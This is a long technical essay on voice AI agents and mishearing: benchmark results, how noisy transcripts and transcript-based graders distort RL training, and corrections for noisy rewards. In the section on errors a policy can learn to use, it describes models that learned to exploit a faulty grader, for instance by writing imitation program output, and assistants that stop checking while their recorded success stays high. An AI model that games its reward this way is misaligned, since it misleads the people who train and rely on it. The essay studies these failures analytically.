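Mishearing was still a serious problem in August. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer speech-to-speech models in six settings, five of them telephone service lines. The best model completed 49% of tasks. The pooled word error rate on credentials that callers read out over the telephone was 17.1%, which the researchers describe as about one credential in six.

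| Model | Word error rate on spoken credentials | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 10.4% | 43.3% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 14.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 15.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 33.3% | 1.1% |

As in EVA-Bench, the models that misheard more tended to complete fewer tasks, and the same doubt applies. GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini is a smaller version of GPT-Realtime-2.1, so it probably reasons less well too. Nova 2 Sonic, Amazon's model, made fewer tool calls than the task needed in 58% to 95% of its conversations, depending on the service line. Its error rate covers only the minority of conversations in which it tried to use a credential. GPT-Realtime-2.1, the model with the fewest errors, completed 67% of the travel tasks but only 20% of the banking ones, a difference too large to attribute to hearing without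 further evidence.

In other tests from the second half of the year, task difficulty affected success more than sound quality did. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which covers 3,300 simulated calls, agents completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones, and every agent did worst on the complex ones. Some failures were procedural, such as replacing a lost bank card without first offering to freeze it. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests calls that several people share. Having four to seven people on a call instead of two or three cut the leading commercial agents' success by a relative 20% to 29%. Realistic acoustics changed success by less than 9% for most of the capable systems, though one lost 29%.

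The type of background sound can matter more than whether there is any. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a harder version of the earlier test, street noise did no harm, since agents completed 41.4% of calls with it and 38.7% without any noise. Café chatter cut the share to 27.4%, and a television playing near the caller cut it to 8.6%. Other people's speech is a particular problem because an agent may mistake it for the caller's. The researchers had left noise reduction off in some set-ups, so a system tuned for noisy rooms might do better.

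Completion rates like these can't separate the television calls that failed because the agent misheard a word from those that failed because it responded to speech from the television. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) describes a more precise approach, which is to mark the word that matters in the original recording, alter only that stretch of sound and see whether the agent acts differently. This would extend the corrected-transcript test to speech-to-speech models, which have no transcript to correct.

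## Errors in what the assistant hears and errors in what the grader reads

During training, a mishearing can change what the policy acts on (observation noise) or the score its action receives (reward noise). A single wrong transcript can cause both. Observation noise alone slows learning, but the assistant can still learn what callers want. With reward noise, it can learn something else.

Let w be the caller's words, t the transcript and a the assistant's action. In the order-fifteen call, w contains "fifteen", t contains "fifty", and a is the cancellation of order fifty. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a | t).

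### When only the assistant mishears

Suppose the reward R(w, a) depends on what the caller really said and what the assistant did. A simulator can supply such a reward because it knows what its caller wants. The expected reward is then

Σ P(w) P(t | w) π(a | t) R(w, a)

where the sum runs over all words, transcripts and actions. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters in small steps in whichever direction raises this sum. Training changes only π. The caller's choice of words, P(w), and the recogniser's errors, P(t | w), don't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is the average over calls of

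R(w, a) × ∇ log π(a | t)

A developer can compute this from the transcript, the action and the score. The estimate is unbiased (its average over many calls is the true gradient), even though the policy never receives w. In *Reinforcement learning for parameter estimation in statistical spoken dialogue systems*, Jurčíček, Thomson and Young (2012) derived the same result for whole conversations. They wrote the probability of a conversation as a product of terms for the caller's behaviour, the recogniser's output and the policy's choices. The gradient of its logarithm contains only the policy's terms.

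Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) trained policies this way in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces*. The policy chose its replies using a belief based on noisy input. The simulator counted a conversation as a success only if the system offered a restaurant that matched the simulated caller's actual goal and supplied all the other details the caller requested.

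Mishearing makes each call less informative. Suppose the transcript reads "cancel order fifty" and the assistant obeys. With a perfect recogniser, obeying would earn the same reward every time. If one such transcript in five is wrong, the assistant earns a reward of 1 on 80% of calls and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Estimating the average reward with a standard error of two percentage points then takes 0.16 / 0.02² = 400 calls.

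Errors in what the assistant hears also change which policy is best. The assistant can't know what the caller actually said, so it should choose the action with the highest average reward over everything the caller might have said, given the transcript. Suppose a shop's recogniser gets the order number wrong in 20% of calls, and the assistant earns a reward of 1 for cancelling the right order. An assistant that acts at once succeeds 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.80. One that reads the number back first succeeds 97% of the time, because callers catch 17 of every 20 mishearings. The developer deducts 0.05 for the extra turn, which leaves an average reward of 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92.

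Reading back would no longer be worthwhile with a good enough recogniser. If mishearing has probability m and callers still catch 85% of the errors, reading back raises the expected reward by 0.85m and lowers it by 0.05, so it helps only when m is above about 6%. Similarly, a hand-written policy that Jurčíček and colleagues describe asks the caller to confirm a value when the system's belief in that value is between 0.3 and 0.9, but not when the belief is higher. A policy can learn such a threshold, but the threshold suits only the noise in its training calls, so an assistant trained on clear lines will probably confirm too little on bad ones.

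### When the grader reads the transcript

Suppose instead that the grader has only the transcript, so the reward becomes g(t, a). The same derivation gives an unbiased gradient, but of a different objective, the average of g. More calls make the estimate more precise but no closer to what callers want. If the grader checks whether the assistant carried out the request in the transcript, the best policy is to obey the transcript. The scores may also vary less. In the example above, obeying "cancel order fifty" now always gets a reward of 1, so the variance falls from 0.16 to zero.

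Not every signal computed from the recogniser's output changes the objective. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained a neural network to predict a conversation's final reward from the system's beliefs, which came from recognised speech. They kept the real final reward and added some feedback after each turn, equal to the change in the prediction φ:

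extra reward = φ(after the turn) − φ(before the turn)

This version leaves out the usual discount on later rewards. Over a whole call, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the last minus the first. If the developer sets the last prediction to zero, this difference doesn't depend on what the assistant did. A prediction distorted by mishearing can then slow learning but can't change which policy is best. If the prediction replaced the final reward, mishearing could change which policy is best.

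For a reward that records only success or failure, two error rates describe the grader. Let p be the true success rate of an action, e0 the chance that the grader records a failure as a success, and e1 the chance that it records a success as a failure. A recorded success is either a true success that the grader got right, which has probability p(1 − e1), or a failure that it got wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e0. Adding the two gives

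expected recorded reward = e0 + (1 − e0 − e1)p

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation for automatic graders of mathematics answers. If e0 and e1 are the same for every action and add up to less than one, the recorded reward rises with the true success rate p, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For example, with e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, true success rates of 0.80 and 0.97 become recorded rates of 0.66 and about 0.78. The order is preserved, but the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to about 12.

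Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how such noise affects training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, a model answers the same prompt several times, and the method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In their analysis, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J = 1 − e0 − e1. Wrong answers die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no trend if it is zero. When the researchers trained a small language model to write Python with randomly flipped rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

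The theory predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning without changing where it ends, but real training runs stop before reaching that point. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the Python model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false successes.

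The ranking can also fail under uniform noise if the developer subtracts a separate penalty for extra turns. Noise shrinks the difference in recorded success but doesn't shrink the penalty. In the shop, reading back raises true success by 0.17 and incurs a penalty of 0.05, so it looks worthwhile only if 0.17 × J is greater than 0.05, which means J must be above about 0.29.

### How a transcript grader removes the read-back

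Suppose the shop's grader marks a call as a success if the assistant cancelled a real order whose number matches the last one the caller gives in the transcript. The calculation also assumes that:

- every misheard number matches a real order;
- the assistant does exactly what the transcript requests, and nothing else goes wrong;
- callers who are not asked about the number never object to the wrong one;
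- the recogniser gets the number right when a caller corrects it.

An assistant that acts at once now scores 1.00. It cancels the right order in 80% of calls. In the other 20% it cancels the wrong order, but the grader marks this as a success because it matches the order in the transcript. Reading back scores 0.95, which is 1.00 minus the deduction of 0.05. When the caller says "No, fifteen", the correction appears in the transcript and the assistant follows it. When the caller misses the error, the assistant cancels the wrong order, but the grader again marks this as a success because it matches the transcript.

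| | True success | True value after cost | Recorded value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Read back first | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Training on the recorded values would remove the read-back and lower the true success rate from 97% to 80%. The recorded success rate would stay at 100%, so it would not show the drop.

In the flip-rate formula, both actions have e0 = 1 and e1 = 0. The grader records every failure as a success, so J is zero and the recorded success rate does not depend on the true one. The rewards for the two actions then differ only by the deduction for the extra turn.

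Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would greatly magnify this small difference. If half of a group of calls score 1.00 and half score 0.95, the average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025. The normalised scores are then +1 and −1, the same as if one action had always succeeded and the other had always failed. The loss of the read-back may also be hard to reverse. In the model of Rad and colleagues, training cannot bring back a behaviour whose probability has reached zero, because the policy never tries it and so never earns a reward for it. Fixing the grader later would not by itself restore the read-back.

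The result depends heavily on the assumption that misheard numbers match real orders. Let k be the share of misheard numbers that do, and suppose that calls with the other misheard numbers fail as in variant A. The grader correctly records those failures, so e0 falls from 1 to k for both actions. The true values remain 0.80 and 0.92, while the recorded values become 0.80 + 0.20k for acting at once and 0.92 + 0.03k for reading back.

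| Share of misheard numbers that match a real order | Act at once, recorded | Read back, recorded | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.920 | Reading back |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.935 | Reading back |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.943 | Acting at once |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.950 | Acting at once |

The change comes at about 71%. A shop with two-digit order numbers could easily be above that, while one with long random codes would be far below it, because a wrong digit would almost always produce a code that doesn't exist. The risk is probably higher for dates, quantities and sums of money, where nearly any misheard value is possible.

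The value of reading back depends just as heavily on how well it works. At the 24–37% correction rates from the τ-Elicitation tests, reading back in the invented shop would be worth between 0.80 and 0.82, hardly more than acting at once. A transcript grader that removed reading back would then do little immediate harm, but the assistant would lose any reason to get better at it.

When the error rates differ between actions, a transcript grader can reverse the ranking without any deduction. Suppose an assistant looks up the caller's account, as in variant D, and so works out the right order in 15 of the 20 misheard calls in every 100. If it never overrides a correct transcript, its true success rate is 95%. The grader marks those 15 calls as errors and the five remaining failures as successes, so the recorded success rate is 85%. An assistant that acts at once has a recorded rate of 100% but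 a true rate of only 80%. Both assistants have e0 = 1, but e1 is 0 for the one that acts at once and 15/95, or about 16%, for the one that checks the account.

These results are derived from invented figures. Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured, by training a model, how grader errors affect agents on multi-step tasks. The evidence on training therefore comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and it applies to voice assistants only by analogy.

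### Corrections for noisy rewards

If the error rates are known, the flip-rate formula can be run backwards. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each recorded reward with

corrected reward = (recorded reward − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

With e0 = 0.1 and e1 = 0.2, a recorded success becomes 1.29 and a recorded failure becomes −0.14. The average of these values equals the true success rate, though they look odd for single calls. The correction also increases variance. The researchers' upper bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/J², so it doubles at J = 0.7 and is 100 times as large at J = 0.1. At J = 0, as in the read-back example, the correction divides by zero.

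In their experiments on five Atari games, estimating the error rates and correcting the rewards raised average scores by 84.6% with 10% noise and by 80.8% with 30% noise. The main version of the method assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the true reward. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) similarly assumes that the distribution of the recorded reward depends only on the true reward.

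The method estimates the error rates by collecting repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common reward as true. This works if errors are occasional and independent. But if a recogniser turns "Rachyl" into "Rachel" every time, and the grader reads that transcript, the most common reward will be wrong and the method will treat it as true.

Cai and colleagues use the same formula, which they call the backward correction, and add a forward correction that needs only e1. The forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies each update by e1 after a recorded success and by e1 − 1 after a recorded failure. On average, the update then points in the true direction, scaled by J. To estimate e1, they had a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a strict rule had rejected. This method suits mathematics, where rules often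 reject correct answers because of their format.

It suits the shop much less well. The transcript grader's errors there are false successes, and an appeal that reconsiders only recorded failures would miss them all. The estimate of e1 would be zero, so every recorded success would have a weight of zero, and there would be no recorded failures to learn from. An appeal could help the assistant that looks up the account, but only if the second grader had better evidence than the transcript. Otherwise the second grader would probably reject the same correct cancellations.

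Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every prompt and answer, and that, given whether an answer is correct, the grader's errors don't depend on what the policy chose. Cai and colleagues tested violations of the first assumption by training a small mathematics model with a grader that wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and wrongly accepted 20% of incorrect answers. The model's average score fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections can therefore still help when the error rates vary somewhat.

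Mishearing is a harder case because the policy and the grader share the error. The misheard word that leads the assistant to cancel order fifty also leads the grader to approve the cancellation. Error rates also differ by action, as the account-checking assistant shows, and by the caller's accent, the telephone line and the kind of entity. The closest test that Gupta and Joshi describe took its wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes, so the answers and the model shared the same errors. The forward correction failed in that test even with the true error rates.

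### Errors that a policy can learn to use

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question and the answer. They trained two language models on sums with decimals, using a grader whose mistakes they controlled. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose at first but stopped short of its normal level. When the word was "python", the models learned to write imitation program output with arbitrary numbers, and accuracy collapsed almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse even if the grader accepted few wrong answers at first, because training made the rewarded mistakes more common.

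Another of their graders, which resembles the one in the shop, accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about the fiftieth training step, it was rewarding nearly every answer, so the models had little to learn from and their accuracy levelled off. A voice assistant can't make a recogniser mishear, but it can learn to obey the transcript without question, which a transcript grader always rewards. By analogy, we should expect the assistant to stop checking and then stop improving, while its recorded success rate stays high.

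Some graders that accept too much do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that passed some incorrect programs but still separated right from wrong on average. Training didn't amplify the errors in any of the three model families. But close to half of the undeserved reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in particular tasks. A transcript grader could likewise look acceptable across all calls but be badly wrong about the few kinds of request that depend on a spoken code.

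### Where a correction has to get its information

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) allow the error to depend on the situation, which fits mishearing better than a constant flip rate. They prove that without some limit on the possible errors, no learning method can do well in general. For every policy, there is a possible world in which its loss is at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer. The proof pairs each world with an opposite one that produces identical observations. For example, suppose a log shows "fifty" in the transcript, order fifty cancelled and a score of 1. The caller could have wanted fifty or fifteen, and no calculation on that log can determine which.

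Even strong limits may not be enough. The researchers construct an easy environment with at most two corrupted situations, in which an agent that tries to infer the true reward can still end up with nearly the worst possible result. They propose letting the agent learn about the same outcome from several sources. If at most q sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than 2q of them gives the right answer. A single source known to be safe is also enough.

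If ten language models grade a voice assistant and all read "fifty" in the same transcript, they are only one source of evidence about what the user said. Separate graders can also share habits. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models used as judges counted for about two independent votes.

The recording is a better source than the transcript, though it doesn't show how a name such as "Rachyl" is spelled. In the invented shop, somebody who listened to 100 calls in which the assistant acted at once and 100 in which it read the number back would expect success rates of about 80% and 97%. The standard error of the difference would be about four points, so a 17-point gap would be easy to detect. The sample could also provide an error rate for each action. With k at 50%, for example, both actions have e0 = 0.5, and the backward correction turns recorded success rates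 of 0.90 and 0.985 into the true 0.80 and 0.97.

Listening to a sample may not be enough if the rest of training still rewards the error. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect grader at every tenth step meant that learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing collapse required a perfect grader at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the word that fooled the faulty grader.

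A cheaper option is to give the grader a transcript from a second recogniser. Suppose this recogniser also gets the order number wrong in 20% of calls, but its errors are independent of the first recogniser's and never produce the same wrong number. The grader then rejects 20% of correct cancellations and accepts no wrong ones, whichever action the assistant took. Acting at once scores 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, and reading back scores 0.8 × 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.73, so training would keep the read-back.

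If the assistant takes each action in half of its calls, this grader is wrong about 17.7% of the calls, compared with 11.5% for the original transcript grader. The assistant still learns better from the less accurate grader, because that grader's errors don't depend on what the assistant did. In practice, two recognisers on the same noisy line will sometimes make the same mistake, and the grader will again count each shared mistake as a success.

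## Whether an assistant should be marked down for words it never received

Grading an assistant against the caller's actual words removes the reward for blindly following a wrong transcript. But the language model in a cascade then also loses reward for cancelling order fifty when the caller said a different number, even if "fifty" was the only number it received.

The argument for judging the model against the transcript instead goes like this:

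1. A component should answer only for what it does with its input.
2. In a cascade, the language model's input is the transcript, and it has no access to the audio.
3. If the transcript reads "fifty" and nothing else looks odd, the model can't distinguish this call from one in which the caller really said "fifty".
4. A penalty on this call therefore gives the model nothing to act on. The developer should fix the recogniser.

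Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *MTVA-Bench*, a benchmark from the voice company Smallest AI. They test only the language model in the middle of a cascade, using text that imitates a recogniser's output, to avoid blaming the model for audio components it doesn't control.

The argument for judging against the caller's words starts from the caller:

1. The caller deals with the whole system, and loses order fifty whichever component made the mistake.
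2. The language model can guard against mishearing by reading a number back, asking for a spelling or looking up the account.
3. Whether these checks are worth the extra time depends on how often the transcript is wrong, and a score based on the transcript alone leaves that out.
4. A penalty for acting on wrong transcripts therefore encourages the model to check when checking is worthwhile.

Both sides can accept that the model can't detect which transcripts are wrong. But training averages over many calls, so the model can still learn that one order number in five is wrong. In the invented shop, that error rate was enough to make reading the number back the better policy. An undetectable error is useless for training only if no action by the model could have changed the result.

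The transcript standard makes more sense for comparing language models, because if two models are tested with different speech recognisers, a score based on the caller's words will partly measure the recognisers.

### How EVA-Bench combines the two standards

Bogavelli and colleagues use a language model to grade "faithfulness", meaning whether the assistant kept to what the caller said, what the tools returned and what company policy allows. For a cascade, this grader reads the recogniser's transcript. For example, if a caller says "Kin" but the transcript reads "Kim", the grader is instructed to treat "Kim" as what the assistant received and not to penalise the assistant for the difference. For speech-to-speech models and hybrids, the grader reads the text that the simulated caller was supposed to speak, and is instructed to hold the assistant responsible for mishearing it.

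The task check treats every system the same way, by comparing the final database with the correct one. Suppose the assistant saves the name "Kim" in a record that should contain "Kin". A cascade can pass faithfulness and fail task completion. A speech-to-speech model would probably fail both, because the instructions give the lowest of three ratings for changing a record with a value that has no source. The model would get the middle rating, which counts as a pass, if it used the wrong name only in a harmless lookup and soon corrected it.

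The instructions only partly excuse cascades. The assistant should still allow for transcription errors and clear up ambiguity, especially before making a change it can't undo. Skipping a read-back is normally a minor fault if the saved value matches the transcript. It becomes a major one if the caller has already rejected an earlier read-back or the transcript contains two versions of the same value, and the assistant then fails even if it saves the most recent version. This is close to the legal idea of negligence, because the assistant is blamed for ignoring warning signs it received. Speech-to-speech models have a stricter duty to check, on the grounds that a system working from audio should allow for mishearing.

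The benchmark also uses a grader to score how efficiently a conversation moves forward. The grader is instructed to treat repeating a request after a garbled answer as normal for a voice call. Without this exemption, an assistant could lose marks for repairing a mishearing.

The two kinds of system are judged by different standards, so their faithfulness scores are probably not directly comparable, though this is inferred from the instructions and not measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, the published faithfulness scores average about 0.48 for the seven cascades and 0.24 for the three speech-to-speech models. These scores affect the overall ranking because a call passes on accuracy only if it passes task completion, faithfulness and a check of the assistant's pronunciation. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of tasks but passed on accuracy in 47% of calls, while the cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4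 completed 61% of tasks and passed in 50% of calls.

Most of that reversal probably has other causes. The grader found policy violations in 69% of GPT-Realtime-1.5's calls and 28% of the cascade's. Common violations included changing records without permission and inventing policies, both of which an assistant can do without mishearing anything. The cascade also went silent in many calls, which gave it fewer chances to break a rule.

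Somebody could measure the effect of the double standard without new calls. The benchmark stores both the caller's intended text and the transcript, so the grader could rescore the cascades' saved calls under the speech-to-speech instructions. The opposite test isn't possible, because a speech-to-speech model leaves no reliable record of what it heard. For now, task completion is the safer measure for comparing architectures.

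### Training on what the caller really said

The most direct evidence that such rewards can produce useful repair is fairly old. In *Learning Robust Dialog Policies in Noisy Environments*, Fazel-Zarandi, Casale and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for MovieBot, an Amazon Alexa program that answers questions about films. Their simulated user spoke through a synthesiser, and they added white noise until the word error rate matched that of the deployed recogniser. MovieBot's own speech recognition and language understanding then processed the noisy speech.

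The policy received the recognised request with its confidence scores. It could carry out the request, ask the user to confirm it, or ask for missing information. The simulator had access to the real request, so the reward for carrying out the recognised request depended on whether it matched the real one. *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019) used a similar design, but the policy could ask the user to repeat the request instead of asking for missing information.

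| Event | Reward in 2017 | Reward in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant carries out the right request | +10 | +1 |
| Assistant carries out a wrong request | −12 | −1 |
| Assistant asks for confirmation | −3 | −0.33 |
| Assistant asks for missing information (2017) or a repeat (2019) | −6 | −0.50 |
| User leaves after a right result | +1 | – |
| User leaves after a wrong result | −5 | – |
| User reacts positively | – | +0.17 |
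| User reacts negatively or interrupts | – | −0.17 |

These numbers imply a threshold for asking the user to confirm a request. Let c be the probability that the assistant recognised the request correctly, and assume that one confirmation always settles the matter. Ignoring the last four rows, acting at once in the 2017 version earns 10c − 12(1 − c) on average, while confirming first earns 10 − 3 = 7. Confirming is therefore better when c is below about 86%. For 2019, the threshold is about 84%.

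A reward based on the recognised request would have given the assistant +10 every time it acted at once. Training would then have given the assistant no incentive to ask, as with the transcript grader in the invented shop.

In the 2017 experiment, the better of two learned policies carried out the wrong request 5.0% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a policy with fixed confidence thresholds. That difference is within the margin of error, but the learned policies asked fewer questions and took about 0.2 fewer turns per completed request. In one case the recogniser turned "recommend a popular movie" into "popular movies", with a confidence of only 0.239. The fixed policy asked for confirmation, while the learned one correctly acted at once because the language-understanding component had assigned a fairly high confidence to its interpretation.

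The learned policy also adapted to its simulated user. It used 82% of its clarifying questions to ask for missing information, compared with 61% for the fixed policy, even though these questions carried twice the penalty of confirmations. The simulated user answered confirmations with only yes or no, but repeated the whole request when asked for information. A real caller might well answer "No, fifteen", which would make confirmations more useful than they were in training.

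The 2019 study compared two ways of simulating recognition errors. One added recorded background noise to synthetic speech, and the other replaced words in the text based on errors found in real transcripts. The researchers tested the resulting policies on 2,400 simulated conversations that used recogniser output from real users. Both policies succeeded significantly more often than one that never asked questions. The policy trained with text errors caught 51% of the misrecognised turns, against 41% for the policy trained with noise, but it asked more questions.

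Sixteen people inside Amazon then tried both policies and gave each an average rating of 3.09 out of 5. None of them tried the policy that never asked, so the study can't show whether people prefer an assistant that checks.

These experiments covered short questions about films, and the policies received confidence scores that many current cascades don't pass on. Neither study trained a second policy on transcript-based rewards, so the claim that such a policy would stop asking is inferred rather than observed. More recently, Fan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning closed much of the performance gap in a setting where misheard values were the main cause of failure.

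### Noise and needless questions

Some mishearings are beyond the policy's control. Suppose the recogniser mishears an order number as "fifty" with high confidence, order fifty exists, and a hurried caller says yes to every read-back. The assistant cancels the wrong order whether it acts at once or reads the number back first. The penalty is the same for either action, so it gives no information about which is better and only makes the rewards more variable.

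GRPO can remove some of this noise because it compares several attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt starts from the same wrong transcript and none can recover, they all score zero and the failure doesn't affect training.

However, grouping attempts this way creates a different problem when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the assistant acts at once in half of its attempts and reads back in the other half. In the invented shop, four groups in five would start from a correct transcript. In those groups, reading back earns only 0.05 less, because of the deduction for the extra turn, but the division turns this into a score of −1. In the groups with a wrong transcript, reading back earns 0.80 more on average, yet its normalised score averages only about +0.85. Since correct transcripts are four times as common, training would remove the read-back even though every reward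 was accurate. Without the division, reading back keeps its true advantage of 0.12 per call. These results are again derived from the shop's invented figures.

A penalty can also be too large. If the 2017 experiment had deducted 100 points for a wrong request instead of 12, confirmation would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of correct recognition was below about 97%. Near that threshold, about 97 of every 100 confirmations would be for requests the assistant had already recognised correctly. That may be reasonable before a bank transfer, but it would be tiresome when someone wants to know who directed a film. The penalty should therefore reflect how much the mistake harms the caller.

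Experiments with text models suggest that a correct outcome reward may still produce too few questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) added a bonus that affected when the model asked and a reward for how useful its questions were. With neither addition, the model asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. Removing just the bonus sharply reduced questions about ambiguous queries and roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In some of those failures, the model answered its own question.

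A model can also lose a useful habit during training. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes training a text model to work out which object a user meant. In one GRPO run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the episodes that needed two or three. The problem was hard to see from the average reward, which was 0.881, not far below the 0.918 achieved with another training method.

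Developers can reward good clarifying questions directly. In *SpeakRL* (2025), a language model graded the quality of a text agent's questions, and training used that grade instead of task success. The trained agent's success rate was 80% higher than the original model's. This approach suits requests that are visibly incomplete, but a grader that reads only the transcript may judge a question about "Cancel order fifty" unnecessary because the request looks complete.

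### What a split score would need

One solution is to keep two scores. The system score records whether the caller got what they asked for. The policy score measures how good the assistant's decision was, given the information it had:

policy score = Σ P(w | t) R(w, a)

The sum runs over everything the caller might have said, w, with each possibility weighted by its probability given the input t. In the invented shop, acting at once gets a policy score of 0.80 and reading back gets 0.92, whatever happens in a particular call. If a caller misses the error in a read-back, the system score records a failure, but the policy score is still 0.92.

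For a single decision, training on this policy score gives the same average gradient as training on the true outcome. The assistant's choice depends on the caller's words only through its input, so averaging over the possible words changes only the amount of noise. The assistant isn't marked down because one transcript happened to be wrong, but it still learns to check when transcripts are often wrong.

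P(w | t) is hard to estimate. A developer needs recordings with verified transcripts to learn how often the recogniser confuses particular values, and the rates will differ between accents and telephone lines. The input must also include everything the assistant could have used, such as confidence scores, account records and earlier turns. If the developer leaves out a warning sign, the policy score will not penalise the assistant for ignoring it. To score a question, the developer must also estimate how callers would respond to it.

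Mishra and colleagues' benchmark already keeps some of the necessary records. It stores the caller's intended text separately from the damaged text that the model receives, and a grader checks whether the model repaired the damage. In one test of this grader, accepting a corrupted identifier lowered the rating from 5 to 3. The repair score doesn't apply to calls without damage. But only 10 of the 490 scenarios have scripted recognition errors, which the researchers consider too few for general conclusions about how models handle these errors.

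Scoring repair separately is an older idea than language models. Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* proposed a measure called implicit recovery, for how well a dialogue manager handles errors from different levels of analysis.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines several more detailed measures. Confirmation recall is the share of necessary confirmations that the assistant made, and confirmation precision is the share of its confirmations that were necessary. If a confirmation counts as necessary only when the transcript was wrong, an assistant in the invented shop that always reads the number back has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 20%, although reading back is the better policy. A policy score should instead count a confirmation as necessary if the risk justified asking at the time.

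Another of these measures is the probability that the system reaches the caller's goal after a recognition error. It isolates recovery better than overall success does, but it could mislead when the systems being compared use different recognisers. A better recogniser may make fewer errors, but mostly ones that are hard to notice, so the same language model could appear worse at recovering from them.

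For a speech-to-speech model, the input t is the audio itself. EVA-Bench scores such a model against the intended text even if café noise has covered a word, so the model can also lose marks for words it never received. A fair policy score would need listeners to label which words were audible on the recording. If they labelled "fifteen" as clear, the model should have recognised it.

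## Why logged calls can make careful behaviour look harmful

Suppose a company logs 2,000 calls and records every outcome correctly. Half of the callers were in quiet rooms and half were on noisy lines. The assistant usually confirmed the request when the line was noisy and acted at once when it was quiet.

| | Confirmed first | Acted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet calls | 95 of 100 succeeded (95%) | 810 of 900 succeeded (90%) |
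| Noisy calls | 630 of 900 succeeded (70%) | 50 of 100 succeeded (50%) |
| All calls | 725 of 1,000 succeeded (72.5%) | 860 of 1,000 succeeded (86%) |

Confirming did better in both quiet and noisy calls, yet over all calls it looks worse by 13.5 percentage points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 900 of the 1,000 confirmed calls were noisy, and noisy calls often fail whatever the assistant does.

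The noise is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome. It makes the assistant more likely to ask a question and the call more likely to fail. A poor connection or an accent unfamiliar to the recogniser can have the same two effects. The question itself raises the chance of success, so a simple comparison of calls with and without questions mixes the harm from the noise with the benefit of asking.

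Every label here is right, unlike in the transcript-grader example, so a better grader would not help. More calls would not help either, because the misleading 13.5-point gap already looks highly significant with 2,000 calls, where its standard error is about 1.8 points.

### Training on new calls and on old ones

An assistant that learns from its own calls largely avoids this problem. It chooses actions at random with probabilities set by its input, so noise can affect the choice only through that input. If that input is only the transcript, the assistant will confirm equally often in quiet and noisy calls that produce the same transcript, so it is fair to compare the calls where it confirmed with those where it didn't. This is why the policy gradient was unbiased in the earlier derivation.

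Developers lose the protection when they train on calls that another system or a person handled. An older assistant may have asked a question because its confidence score was low, or a human operator may have asked one because the line crackled, and the log may contain neither reason. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) points out that evaluation from logs normally assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decisions and the results. Researchers often leave this assumption unstated, although even automated systems at technology companies depend on unlogged features.

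If a reward model learns from old calls that read-backs are associated with low ratings, it will also give read-backs low rewards in new calls during live training.

Importance weighting is a standard way to reuse old calls. The developer divides each outcome by the probability that the old system would take that action. In the example, the old system confirmed 10% of quiet calls and 90% of noisy ones, so the estimated success rate for always confirming is

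(95/0.1 + 630/0.9) / 2,000 = 82.5%

The same calculation for always acting at once gives 70%. Confirming is really worth 12.5 points over this mix of calls.

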